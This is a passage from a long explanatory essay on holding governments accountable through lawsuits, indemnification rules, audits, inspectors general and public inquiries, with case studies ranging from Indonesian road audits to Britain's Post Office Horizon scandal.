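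Rosenthal argues that damages use up money that politicians want for other purposes. A mayor whose city pays a $5 million judgment has $5 million less for road repairs, a new school or a tax cut, any of which might win votes. The person who receives the money sees it as something they were owed and is unlikely to be grateful to the mayor. Elected officials therefore have a political reason to prevent injuries that the city would have to pay for.

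As evidence, Rosenthal points to the laws that the federal government and 49 states have passed to protect themselves from many tort suits. Such laws have natural opponents, including trial lawyers, trucking firms that lose money because of badly designed roads, and groups that campaign against police brutality. Rosenthal knew of no organized lobby for these laws apart from governments themselves. Chicago's officials often asked taxpayer groups and public employee unions for help with immunity bills, and never got it. Rosenthal concludes that politicians pass these laws because they dislike paying damages.

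The history of patent law also suggests that legislators are much more relaxed about liability when another government has to pay. Congress once made states liable for damages if they infringed a patent, but the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1999. Patent owners had enough influence to get the law through Congress, but they failed to persuade the states to accept the same liability voluntarily.

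All this is good evidence that officials dislike paying damages, which contradicts the most extreme reading of Levinson. It is weaker evidence that they respond by preventing harm. A government can avoid paying without making anyone safer, either by passing an immunity law or by having its lawyers wear plaintiffs down. A company can also fight claims, but it can't pass a law to make itself immune.

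Rosenthal concedes that politicians may ignore costs that come due after the next election, but replies that most of them plan long careers. Still, lawsuits against governments can be very slow. The Martin family is still in court nine years after the FBI mistakenly raided its house, longer than two terms for most mayors. The payouts can also be small relative to a government's budget. New York City paid about $70 million over police misconduct between 1994 and 1996, roughly a tenth of one percent of what it spent.

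Even Rosenthal doesn't want governments to pay for every wrong. For ordinary accidents, Rosenthal thinks voters often supply enough pressure already, and jurors are poorly placed to judge how a city should divide a limited budget. The case for making governments pay is stronger when they violate the Constitution, which protects people whom the majority may be happy to mistreat. The young men in Levinson's example can't rely on elections, so damages may be one of the few sources of pressure on their side. Levinson and Rosenthal still disagree about whether damages are enough pressure.

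### What lawsuits reveal

A lawsuit might also change a government's behavior by exposing misconduct. Myriam Gilles's *In Defense of Making Government Pay* (2001) accepts that damages deter only when they create political problems for the government, and argues that litigation makes this happen. Plaintiffs have a financial reason to uncover misconduct, and discovery gives them access to internal documents. A verdict then publicly establishes who was at fault, and the publicity hurts the officials in charge.

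Rosenthal finds this implausible. Journalists and political opponents already have good reasons to look for misconduct, and few lawsuits attract any coverage. Tort plaintiffs didn't uncover Watergate or the Iran-Contra affair. In Los Angeles, the police department's own investigation exposed the corruption of its Rampart division, and the video of officers beating Rodney King caused outrage long before anyone sued. Rosenthal adds that officials who fear embarrassment can use taxpayers' money to buy a secret settlement, and may overpay for it.

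Famous scandals are a demanding test, however, and lawsuits may be more useful for revealing smaller problems that no journalist would notice. In 2012 Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, looked at a handful of police departments that analyze the suits brought against them. The suits alleged misconduct that had not appeared in civilian complaints or in officers' own reports. Large payouts can also prompt a wider inquiry. After several years of big settlements and judgments against the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, the county appointed a commission to investigate it.

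These examples show that a government can learn from lawsuits if it wants to. But few police departments study their lawsuits this way, and the lawyers defending a department have little reason to share the plaintiffs' allegations within it.

Gilles also argues that damages against individual officers are unlikely to make them too timid. Qualified immunity already protects officers unless they violated a clearly established right, and the conduct still open to damages is so bad that the ideal amount of it is zero. But the damages themselves can deter an officer only if the officer expects to pay them.

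### Whose budget pays

The agency that caused the harm pays nothing for most successful tort claims against the US government. In 1956 Congress created the Judgment Fund, which pays most court judgments against the United States and most settlements that the Justice Department reaches. The fund is a permanent appropriation with no upper limit, so Congress doesn't have to vote on each payment. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, an agency normally uses its own budget only when it settles a claim itself for $2,500 or less.

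Suppose the chemical plant in the earlier example belonged to a federal agency. The agency would pay $2 million a year for the cooling system out of its own budget, but the Judgment Fund would get all the savings on damages. A manager who cared only about the agency's budget wouldn't buy it, even if every victim could sue and win.

The fund also weakens Rosenthal's argument at the federal level. Rosenthal thinks legislators can keep watch on careless agencies because agencies must ask them every year for money to pay judgments, but federal agencies don't have to ask. The fund helps victims, who no longer have to wait for Congress to appropriate money to pay them.

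Congress has made some exceptions. Agencies must repay the fund when they lose certain contract disputes, and a 2002 law also requires them to repay it for discrimination and for retaliation against whistleblowers. The US Postal Service pays its own tort judgments. Congress could require repayment for negligence too, but an agency that had to repay a very large award might cut services, which would hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

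The best data on who pays come from suits against the police. Victims usually sue officers personally, partly because a city isn't automatically liable when its officers violate the Constitution. In *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) collected records from 44 of the largest US law enforcement agencies and 37 smaller ones. Over six years, people who sued over civil rights violations recovered more than $735 million. Officers paid 0.02% of it, or roughly $150,000, and never paid an award of punitive damages. Their employers paid almost all the rest, a practice called indemnification.

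Even officers who did pay usually paid little. In New York City, officers contributed in 34 cases, and the median payment was $2,125, according to Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014). Only one New York officer paid a whole settlement, which was $16,500 for an attack by his dog while he was off duty.

Federal officers also seldom pay. James Pfander, Alexander Reinert and Schwartz studied successful constitutional claims against federal prison staff and found that the staff themselves paid less than 1% of the money. Stephen Vladeck, in *Damages as a Missing Deterrent*, argues that federal officers today have almost no chance of even losing such a suit, and that a new law restoring these suits would easily reduce violations. It might, but the government would probably pay, so the effect would depend on how it treated officers who had cost it money,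 or on how much officers disliked being defendants.

Indemnification doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence. *Defending Qualified Immunity*, a law review article, presents the standard argument that indemnification gives a cost-conscious employer a reason to train its staff, just as vicarious liability does for a company. But a city has that reason only if it cares about the cost, and it may have to raise taxes or, more likely, cut services to pay.

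The Marshall Project (2025) reports that some cities now refuse to indemnify officers or threaten to refuse. Schwartz (2025) describes cities using the threat to bargain with plaintiffs, protect their budgets or send a political message. Although a refusal should in theory make officers more careful, few could pay a large judgment, so it may simply leave the victim with nothing while the city saves money.

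### Do police departments feel the cost?

Many scholars had assumed that police misconduct payouts come from a city's general fund rather than the police department's budget, and some proposed taking the money from the department instead. Schwartz's *How Governments Pay* (2016) tested the assumption with budget records and interviews from 100 jurisdictions, which together employed more than a quarter of the country's law enforcement officers. Half of the agencies contributed something toward suits against them. Of the 62 largest agencies, 36 contributed, and of the 38 smaller ones, 14 contributed to payouts or insurance premiums.

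However, some agencies that contributed didn't really lose anything, because their city or county budgeted a separate allowance for lawsuits. They couldn't spend what was left of it on anything else, and the general fund covered any excess. A chief in that position has no more financial reason to prevent misconduct than one whose city pays everything. To give the chief a reason, the city would have to let the department keep what it saves and make it pay at least some of what it overspends.

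Small departments can be under much more pressure, even if they contribute nothing to payouts. Large cities mostly pay claims themselves, but most American cities and counties are small and rely on liability insurance. Schwartz found that when suits against a small department increased, its insurer sometimes demanded changes to department policies or the removal of particular officers. Some departments that failed to comply lost their coverage and closed. Maywood, California, a city of about 27,000 people, disbanded its police force in 2010 after it lost its insurance, largely because of claims against the police.

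John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, interviewed people in the insurance business for *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017). He found that insurers get departments to rewrite their rules on the use of force and strip searches, change how they train officers, and sometimes dismiss a problem officer or even a chief. An insurer doesn't need votes, and it can raise the premium or stop covering the town. This avoids the weak link in Levinson's argument, because a town council can't easily ignore the loss of its insurance, however popular the police are.

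But insurers try to prevent claims, so they have little reason to prevent harm to people who never sue, or violations that qualified immunity covers. The largest police forces are also the least likely to have an outside insurer.

Having to pay may also make a small government too cautious. Christopher Serkin (2006), in *Big Differences for Small Governments*, argues that local governments are risk-averse, so fear of one large judgment for taking property may stop a town from passing regulations that would do more good than harm. Serkin therefore proposes that local governments pay less than full compensation. A federal agency that can draw on the Judgment Fund has the opposite problem, so a single rule for all governments would probably deter some too much and others too little.

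It remains unclear how much any of this changes what officers do on the street. Schwartz says this link is the hardest to test and the evidence is sparse. Some police officials told her that the cost of lawsuits led them to reduce risks, but others said they would have done so anyway. Rappaport's evidence about insurers also comes mainly from interviews, and a new use-of-force policy doesn't prove that officers use less force.

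### Public and private polluters

Pollution law makes it possible to compare governments with companies that do the same work, because a city's power plant has to meet the same federal standards as a private one. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) expected public facilities to break the rules more often, for reasons much like Levinson's. A public plant rarely has to fear going out of business. As they put it, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to close the US Navy. The manager of a public plant also needs political support to raise money for new equipment.

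They used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The comparisons accounted for differences such as a facility's size, its past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and, for utilities, the source of the water.

| | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
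|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities' monitoring violations | 29% more |
| Power plants and hospitals fined after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities facing formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

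The gaps look smaller in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase is about one percentage point. A public water utility had about one more health violation every 50 years than a similar private one. For monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water on time, the gap was about one every five or six years. Monitoring violations may be a better measure of management than health violations, because a badly run utility can have clean water if it draws on a clean river.

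All four gaps in compliance were statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the comparison from power plants and hospitals to all large sources of air pollution, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer significant. The evidence on enforcement is weaker. The gap in fines was significant, but the gap for water utilities was not, and neither was a 1% gap in whether power plants and hospitals received any sanction. Konisky and Teodoro argue that significance matters less here because their data cover nearly every facility, but the gap in sanctions is so small that it would still be unwise to rely on it.

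This is a study of regulation, so it can't show how governments respond to lawsuits. Most of the violations didn't lead to a claim by an injured person, and fines follow different rules from damages. Public facilities might also do worse for reasons other than weak incentives. Some are providers of last resort, serving people and places that private companies avoid. Some may have older equipment, and the study could control only crudely for the age of a water system. Customers who resist higher water rates can also vote against the officials who propose them, so a manager may know what needs fixing but be unable to pay for it.

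The best policy depends on which explanation is right. If public plants pollute more because regulators are lenient with them, heavier penalties should help. If they pollute more because they can't raise money for repairs, heavier penalties would take away money they need and could make things worse. Konisky suggested both more help for struggling public agencies and stronger incentives, and warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatization, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*.

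Public agencies can also try to change the rules they break. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to complete the Tellico Dam in violation of the Endangered Species Act. Congress then exempted the dam. Like the immunity laws, the exemption let a public body escape legal consequences by political means.

### Patients who cannot sue the military

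American military hospitals provide something closer to an experiment on lawsuits themselves. Under the *Feres* rule, active-duty soldiers can't sue over careless treatment there. Their spouses and children can, and everyone, including the soldiers, can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate how medical care changes when patients can't sue.

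The study combined two comparisons, soldiers with their families and military hospitals with civilian ones, because neither is enough alone. Soldiers are generally younger and fitter than many other patients, and military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability. The study also used the closure of hospitals on some bases, which sent patients to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health.

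Suppose a base hospital closes, and average spending then rises by 10% for family members and by 15% for soldiers. Both groups have moved to civilian hospitals, but only the soldiers have gained a right to sue. If nothing else affected the two groups differently, the extra five percentage points would be the effect of liability. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from suits reduces spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to their health. This weakens the simple case for liability, because if doctors were careful mainly for fear of lawsuits, patients who couldn't sue should have fared worse. The right to sue seems to have led to extra care that didn't make patients measurably healthier. If nobody could sue, the government would save money on that care as well as on damages.

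But the result doesn't show that a hospital would be equally safe if none of its patients could sue. A military hospital that let its infection control slip would still face claims from soldiers' families, so it has a reason to keep up precautions that protect everyone. The same doctors also treat both groups and may carry most of their habits from one to the other. Zabinski and Black's finding that hospital mishaps increased after states capped damages could also be correct, because a cap reduces what a hospital can expect to pay for all of its patients. And "no measurable harm" doesn't rule out injuries too rare or too minor to appear in the data.

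The study also suggests that governments don't simply ignore lawsuits. When a soldier's spouse sues over treatment on a base, the Judgment Fund pays, and neither the doctor nor the hospital loses money. If doctors on bases still treat patients differently when the patients can sue, they must be responding to something else, perhaps the investigation that follows a claim or the damage to their records. Frakes and Gruber's estimate can't settle whether they do, because it depends partly on civilian hospitals, where doctors face ordinary malpractice suits. But it fits Gilles's view that a lawsuit can influence officials who will never have to pay.

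Generalizing from doctors to other officials is risky. Doctors have strong professional standards and usually want their patients to recover, so lawsuits may do little to improve their conduct. A guard in an understaffed prison works under very different pressures, and the public is much less likely to sympathize with prisoners than with patients. Liability could do more good where fewer other forces encourage good conduct, but the military study can't show whether it does.

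### Paying because it is owed

In *Corrective Justice and Constitutional Torts*, Dauenhauer and Wells (2001) answer Levinson by arguing that a government might owe damages even if paying them never changed an official's behavior. They rely on corrective justice, the idea that whoever wrongs someone has a duty to repair the loss. They think taxpayers can fairly bear that duty because taxpayers and the voters who chose the government are largely the same people.

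Rosenthal objects that this is unfair to people who voted for the losing side. Unhappy shareholders can also sell their shares, whereas unhappy taxpayers would have to move away. But people who voted for the losing side pay for every other policy they opposed, and compensating victims seems no different. Without compensation, the victim bears the entire loss and may have voted for the losing side too.

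Rosenthal's other objection is more practical. If compensation is all that liability achieves, a public insurance scheme could provide it much more cheaply than the courts do. It could also pay people whom the discretionary function exception now leaves with nothing. But a scheme that paid regardless of fault wouldn't require any official to explain under oath what had gone wrong.

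## What can audits and independent overseers do that lawsuits cannot?

A public inquiry, like a court, can make officials explain under oath what went wrong. Auditors and other overseers can deal with harm that nobody is in a position to sue over. If a village official steals a fifth of the money for a road, every villager gets a slightly worse road, but no one loses enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

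Auditors and overseers often depend on the institution they are supposed to watch, which weakens them. A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and a president can dismiss an inspector.

### Four kinds of overseer

National audit offices check how governments spend public money. Britain's National Audit Office certifies the accounts of government departments and reports on whether their programs were good value. It has a legal right to the documents it needs, but it may not question the merits of a policy. After a critical report, a committee of MPs usually questions the department's most senior civil servant in public. The office can't order the department to do anything. Brazil and some other countries have courts of accounts, which can fine officials.

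An auditor's right to see documents is less useful when a powerful official refuses to hand them over. In 2002 the head of the US Government Accountability Office sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of meetings about energy policy. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that the auditor had suffered no injury of its own, and the office gave up.

Inspectors general work inside US federal agencies. Congress created most of these posts from 1978 onward, after Watergate. Inspectors general can read their agency's records, interview its employees and subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders, though most can't force outsiders to testify. They report to the head of the agency and to Congress, and they pass suspected crimes to the Justice Department. Some offices are large, such as the one at the Department of Health and Human Services, which had more than 1,600 staff in January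 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS inspector general*.

Citizens who complain to an ombudsman pay nothing and don't need a lawyer. Sweden appointed the first one in 1809. Ombudsmen can criticize conduct that was slow, rude or incompetent but lawful, which a court generally can't. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman can summon witnesses and documents much as a High Court judge can, but can only recommend a remedy. In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 to women whom the government had been too slow to tell about a rise in their pension age. That December the government apologized but refused to pay.

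A public inquiry investigates a single disaster or scandal. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, the chair can compel people to testify and hand over documents, and refusing is a crime. This applies even to the government that set up the inquiry. In 2023 the Cabinet Office lost a court challenge to the Covid inquiry's demand for Boris Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages. Inquiries under the act cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Australia's royal commissions, including the one on the Robodebt welfare scheme, have similar powers to compel evidence.

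How independent an overseer is and how much it can achieve depend largely on who appoints and can remove it, who pays for it, what it may see, whether it may publish, and what happens after a bad finding.

| | UK National Audit Office | US inspector general | UK Parliamentary Ombudsman | UK statutory inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes | The monarch appoints at the request of the Commons; removal needs both houses of Parliament | In the big agencies, the president appoints with the Senate's consent and can remove after telling Congress | The monarch appoints; removal normally needs both houses of Parliament | A minister appoints the chair and can end the inquiry |
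| Who pays | Parliament | Congress, usually in a separate budget line | Parliament | The minister's department |
| What it may see | Documents of the bodies it audits | The agency's records, and outsiders' documents by subpoena | Most documents and witnesses | Documents and witnesses |
| May it publish? | Yes | Yes, except for secret material | Yes, by reporting to Parliament | Usually the minister publishes, and can hold some material back |
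| What follows a bad finding | MPs question officials | Recommendations; prosecutors may act on suspected crimes | A recommended remedy | Recommendations |

No body in the table is strong on all five. A public inquiry has the greatest power to obtain evidence, but the minister who picks its chair and writes its terms of reference may run the department at fault. The ombudsman is hard to remove, but institutions can easily ignore its recommendations. None of the four can order anyone to compensate a victim, which is the main power a court has that they lack.

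### Road money in Java

It is easier to test whether audits change behavior than whether lawsuits do, because a government can choose at random whom to audit. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village had about $8,800 of public money for its project and normally faced about a 4% chance of a central government audit. Olken selected 283 of the villages at random by district. Officials there learned before construction began that the auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

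To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken had engineers dig ten holes in each finished road to see how much material it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He also had four short test roads built without any theft, to learn how much sand and rock normally goes missing during construction. In villages that expected no special audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road's main items was unaccounted for, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Olken estimates that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30%, although one version of the calculation gives a smaller drop that isn't statistically significant.

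The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit itself. Missing spending fell about as much in villages where auditors came only after construction as in those where they also came during it. Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were poor paperwork. In 38% of villages officials hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17% they lacked receipts. Findings like these embarrass officials but don't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. The audits appear to have worked best where the village head faced reelection within two years, cutting missing spending to about 6%. Officials under audit also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check.

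Olken also tried getting villagers to monitor spending, by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for it. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing barely changed. Theft of wages fell substantially, apparently because workers came to fight for their own pay, but theft of sand and rock, which made up most of the budget, did not. Villagers seem to have left it to others to pursue losses that the whole village shared.

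### Random audits in Brazil

Audits are a greater threat to Brazilian mayors than they were to Indonesian village heads. In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it had spent federal money. By February 2015 the office had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. It posts its reports online and sends them to prosecutors, the federal police and the local council.

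The audit lottery selected some municipalities more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare places that had been audited before with places facing their first audit. Because the lottery picked both groups, they should have differed on average only in whether they had an earlier audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the places audited before, but ordinary mismanagement was no lower. An earlier audit also made a subsequent police crackdown or conviction 20% more likely.

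The 8% measures only the additional effect of having been audited before, because every mayor in the Brazilian study already knew that auditors might come. It therefore can't be compared directly with Olken's 30%. The whole program may have reduced corruption by much more, but there was no group of towns without it to compare. Mayors also learned from each other. After police arrested one mayor whom the auditors had exposed, a local blogger reported that the mayor of a nearby town had been seen leaving in a small plane. Where local media could carry the news, an additional audit in a neighboring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%.

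Unlike Olken, Avis and colleagues had to rely on the auditors' own findings to measure corruption, so mayors who had only learned to hide theft better would look more honest. The researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choices that mayors and voters make to work out why corruption fell. In the model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the drop, while voters' ability to throw out a corrupt mayor accounts for much less. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but simpler comparisons supported the same conclusion. They also estimate that if the legal consequences of corruption were 10% greater, corruption would fall by almost 10%. If they are right, much of an audit's value depends on what police, prosecutors and judges do with it.

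### Paying the auditor from a different pocket

In Indonesia and Brazil the auditors worked for the state. Highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plants in the experiment described below normally chose and paid a private firm to do it. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported.

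Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. At the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
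- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

The usual system was nearly useless. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants emitted more particles in their smoke than the law allowed, but engineers who measured the same pollutant found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false number would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut that share by about 80%.

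An auditor's bad readings can come from poor equipment, poor training or a conflict of interest. The experiment can separate these causes because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them in the usual way. Each firm had the same staff and instruments under both systems, so the difference must come from its incentives. This also rules out the possibility that the new system attracted more honest firms.

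However, Duflo and colleagues point out that they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much depends on who pays the auditors. An auditor who expects someone to recheck the readings has a reason to be accurate no matter who pays. Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Paying auditors from a central pool would probably have achieved little if plants had still chosen them, because auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency.

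The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants under the new system were 28% lower, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that several of the economists belong to. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits would have been much less useful if the regulator had never punished anyone.

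Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and the plant still pays, but at a fixed price. Few other industries have followed. Evaluators who test AI models for the companies that build them face a similar conflict of interest.

### Seventeen inspectors general

An inspector general doesn't have to win business from the agency, but the president can dismiss one for almost any reason. Ronald Reagan removed all of them when he took office in 1981 and later reappointed some. Congress has since tried to make removals slower and more embarrassing by requiring the president to give it 30 days' notice and, since 2022, a detailed, case-specific explanation.

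On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without doing either. Each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities." The dismissals included all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" in a statement quoted by Government Executive (2025).

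Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law but refused to give them their jobs back. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that the law guaranteed the inspectors only 30 more days in office, and Reyes held that losing 30 days of work isn't the kind of irreparable harm that justifies reinstatement. A president who ignores the notice rule can therefore remove inspectors sooner than one who obeys it, and at worst the government owes some back pay.

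Reyes put off deciding about back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In summer 2026 the Court struck down the law that protected the commission's members from removal, as CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes. That ruling doesn't by itself settle the inspectors' case, because the notice rule only delays a dismissal. But it makes it doubtful that Congress could give inspectors general stronger protection, such as requiring a president to have good cause to remove them. A case brought by two former immigration judges may show how far the president's removal power extends to lower-ranking officials. A federal appeals court planned to hear it with all its judges in fall 2026.

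The inspectors' offices still exist, and most of their staff kept working under acting heads. The effect of the dismissals on the quality of their reports is hard to measure. But any inspector general about to publish something damaging now knows that the president can fire them the same day and that a court probably won't reinstate them.

A government can also weaken its overseers by withholding money. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that serves all the inspectors general, and websites where many of them publish their reports went offline. The budget office later released part of the money.

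A defendant has no such power over a lawsuit. The president can't dismiss a plaintiff, and a federal judge has the job for life.

### The Post Office and its accounting system

Britain's state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent people even though it had a board, outside auditors and a minister responsible for it.

Most British post offices are small businesses run by subpostmasters, whom the Post Office held responsible for any money missing from their branches. In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon had bugs that could make money seem to be missing when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. It didn't need the police or a public prosecutor to do this, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same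 case. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted about 700 of them.

The warnings reached people who could have acted on them:

- In May 2010 the minister responsible for postal affairs declined to meet Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster who led the campaign against Horizon. (They did meet that October.) Governments kept treating the complaints as a matter for the Post Office's managers.
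- In 2011 the company's auditors, Ernst & Young, warned that controls over Fujitsu staff's access to the system were weak. They were checking whether the company's accounts were reliable, and no review of the convictions followed.
- In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight. The firm reported in 2013 that the Post Office knew of defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office restricted the documents it could see, and ended its contract in 2015.
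- In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had been an expert witness for the prosecution had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped using him, but for seven years it didn't give the advice to the people it had convicted.

Second Sight was the closest thing to an independent overseer in these years, but the Post Office appointed and paid it, controlled its access to documents, and could end its work.

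Bates and 554 others sued. The Post Office tried to have the judge, Peter Fraser, removed from the case and resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the claimants eventually obtained. A former Fujitsu engineer testified that staff there could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In December 2019 Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that its original version was "not remotely robust."

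Twenty years of management and government oversight had failed to uncover this information, and other institutions could now act on it. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had been studying some of the convictions since 2015. It sent the first large group to the appeal courts only in 2020, after Fraser's ruling. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021.

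The suit went much less well for the claimants, who settled for £57.75 million just before the ruling came out. About £46 million went to lawyers and the investors who had paid for the case, leaving roughly £20,000 per person. In 2015, a new Post Office chairman had commissioned a review that recommended further investigation of Horizon, but when the claimants sued in 2016, the Post Office stopped that work on legal advice.

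The suit established what was wrong with Horizon but left largely open who had known and when. A public inquiry, which began in 2020 under a retired judge, Wyn Williams, investigated those questions. It gained the power to compel evidence in 2021 and questioned nearly 300 witnesses, including executives, lawyers, engineers and former ministers. It made public an email that the chief executive, Paula Vennells, wrote in January 2015 while preparing to appear before a committee of MPs. She wrote that she needed to say remote access to branch accounts was impossible, and asked colleagues to supply the reasons.

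The inquiry also looked at harm the court had not needed to measure. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the false shortfalls, and it criticized the government's compensation schemes as slow and unfair. By then the schemes had paid out more than £1 billion. A television drama about Bates, broadcast in January 2024, created much of the urgency. Five months later Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

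The result is therefore hard to credit to any one tool. The suit produced the decisive evidence, but journalists and Second Sight had done much of the early work. Without the inquiry, the public would know far less about the people who made the decisions. The formal overseers lacked either access to Fujitsu's records or a reason to ask for them.

### A duty to tell the truth

The British government wants officials to volunteer such information. Its Public Office (Accountability) Bill is better known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium crush in Sheffield that killed 97 Liverpool soccer fans. An independent panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans (Lawless, 2026, *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

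The bill would impose a duty of candor on public authorities and officials. In inquiries, investigations and inquests they would have to disclose relevant information without being asked, and correct their own errors. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that breaking the duty and misleading the public would both be crimes. Bereaved families would get free legal help at inquests that involve a public authority, whatever their income. The duty would also cover some private companies. The government's notes give the example of a firm whose faulty software causes something like the Horizon scandal.

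Progress has been slow. In January 2026 the government postponed the bill's remaining stages in the House of Commons because of a dispute over the intelligence services, according to Roberts's *Transparency and Trust*. The government later agreed that the duty would apply to the services, with a secure process for secret information. MPs backed the bill unanimously on July 14, according to The Irish Times' *Hillsborough law on transparency in public office unanimously backed by UK MPs* (2026), and it went to the House of Lords. It still wasn't law in late October, when a PoliticsHome opinion article, *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026), argued that it was getting too little scrutiny.

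The duty would probably have sped up the Horizon inquiry, since the Post Office's late disclosure repeatedly delayed hearings. But it may not have prevented the scandal, because it applies only once an inquiry, investigation or inquest is under way, and for most of the Horizon years the subpostmasters couldn't get anyone to start one. The offense of misleading the public could apply earlier, but a prosecutor would first have to learn that a statement was false.

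### When audits and lawsuits replace each other

Audits and lawsuits can substitute for each other when either one would catch and penalize the same wrong. If a factory already expects honest audits and heavy fines, the threat of a lawsuit from its neighbors does less to change its behavior, and vice versa. Adding a second tool then helps less than its results elsewhere would suggest. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis of the Indonesian data, found something similar for two kinds of monitoring. Encouraging villagers to take part substantially reduced missing spending in villages that expected no audit, but had no effect in villages that expected one.

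For many harms, only an audit or only a lawsuit is much use. Audits suit losses spread thinly over the public, such as money stolen from a road budget, while someone who is seriously injured and knows who caused it is better served by a lawsuit, because an auditor's report won't cover their medical costs.

Elsewhere, audits and lawsuits depend on each other. An audit needs someone who can punish the wrongdoing it uncovers, and in Brazil that was largely the police and the courts. Overseers may also need a judge to defend their access to evidence, as the Covid inquiry did. Victims often can't sue until someone with access to the files has found out what happened. But nobody has measured how much more effective the two are together. None of the three experiments compared places where victims could sue with places where they couldn't.

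People depend most on the other ways of holding an institution to account when the law rules one out. When the discretionary function exception stops victims from suing a US agency, its inspector general may be the only independent official with a right to read the agency's files. Dismissing that inspector general does more damage than it would at an agency that victims could sue.

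## What have lawmakers obtained in exchange for limits on liability?

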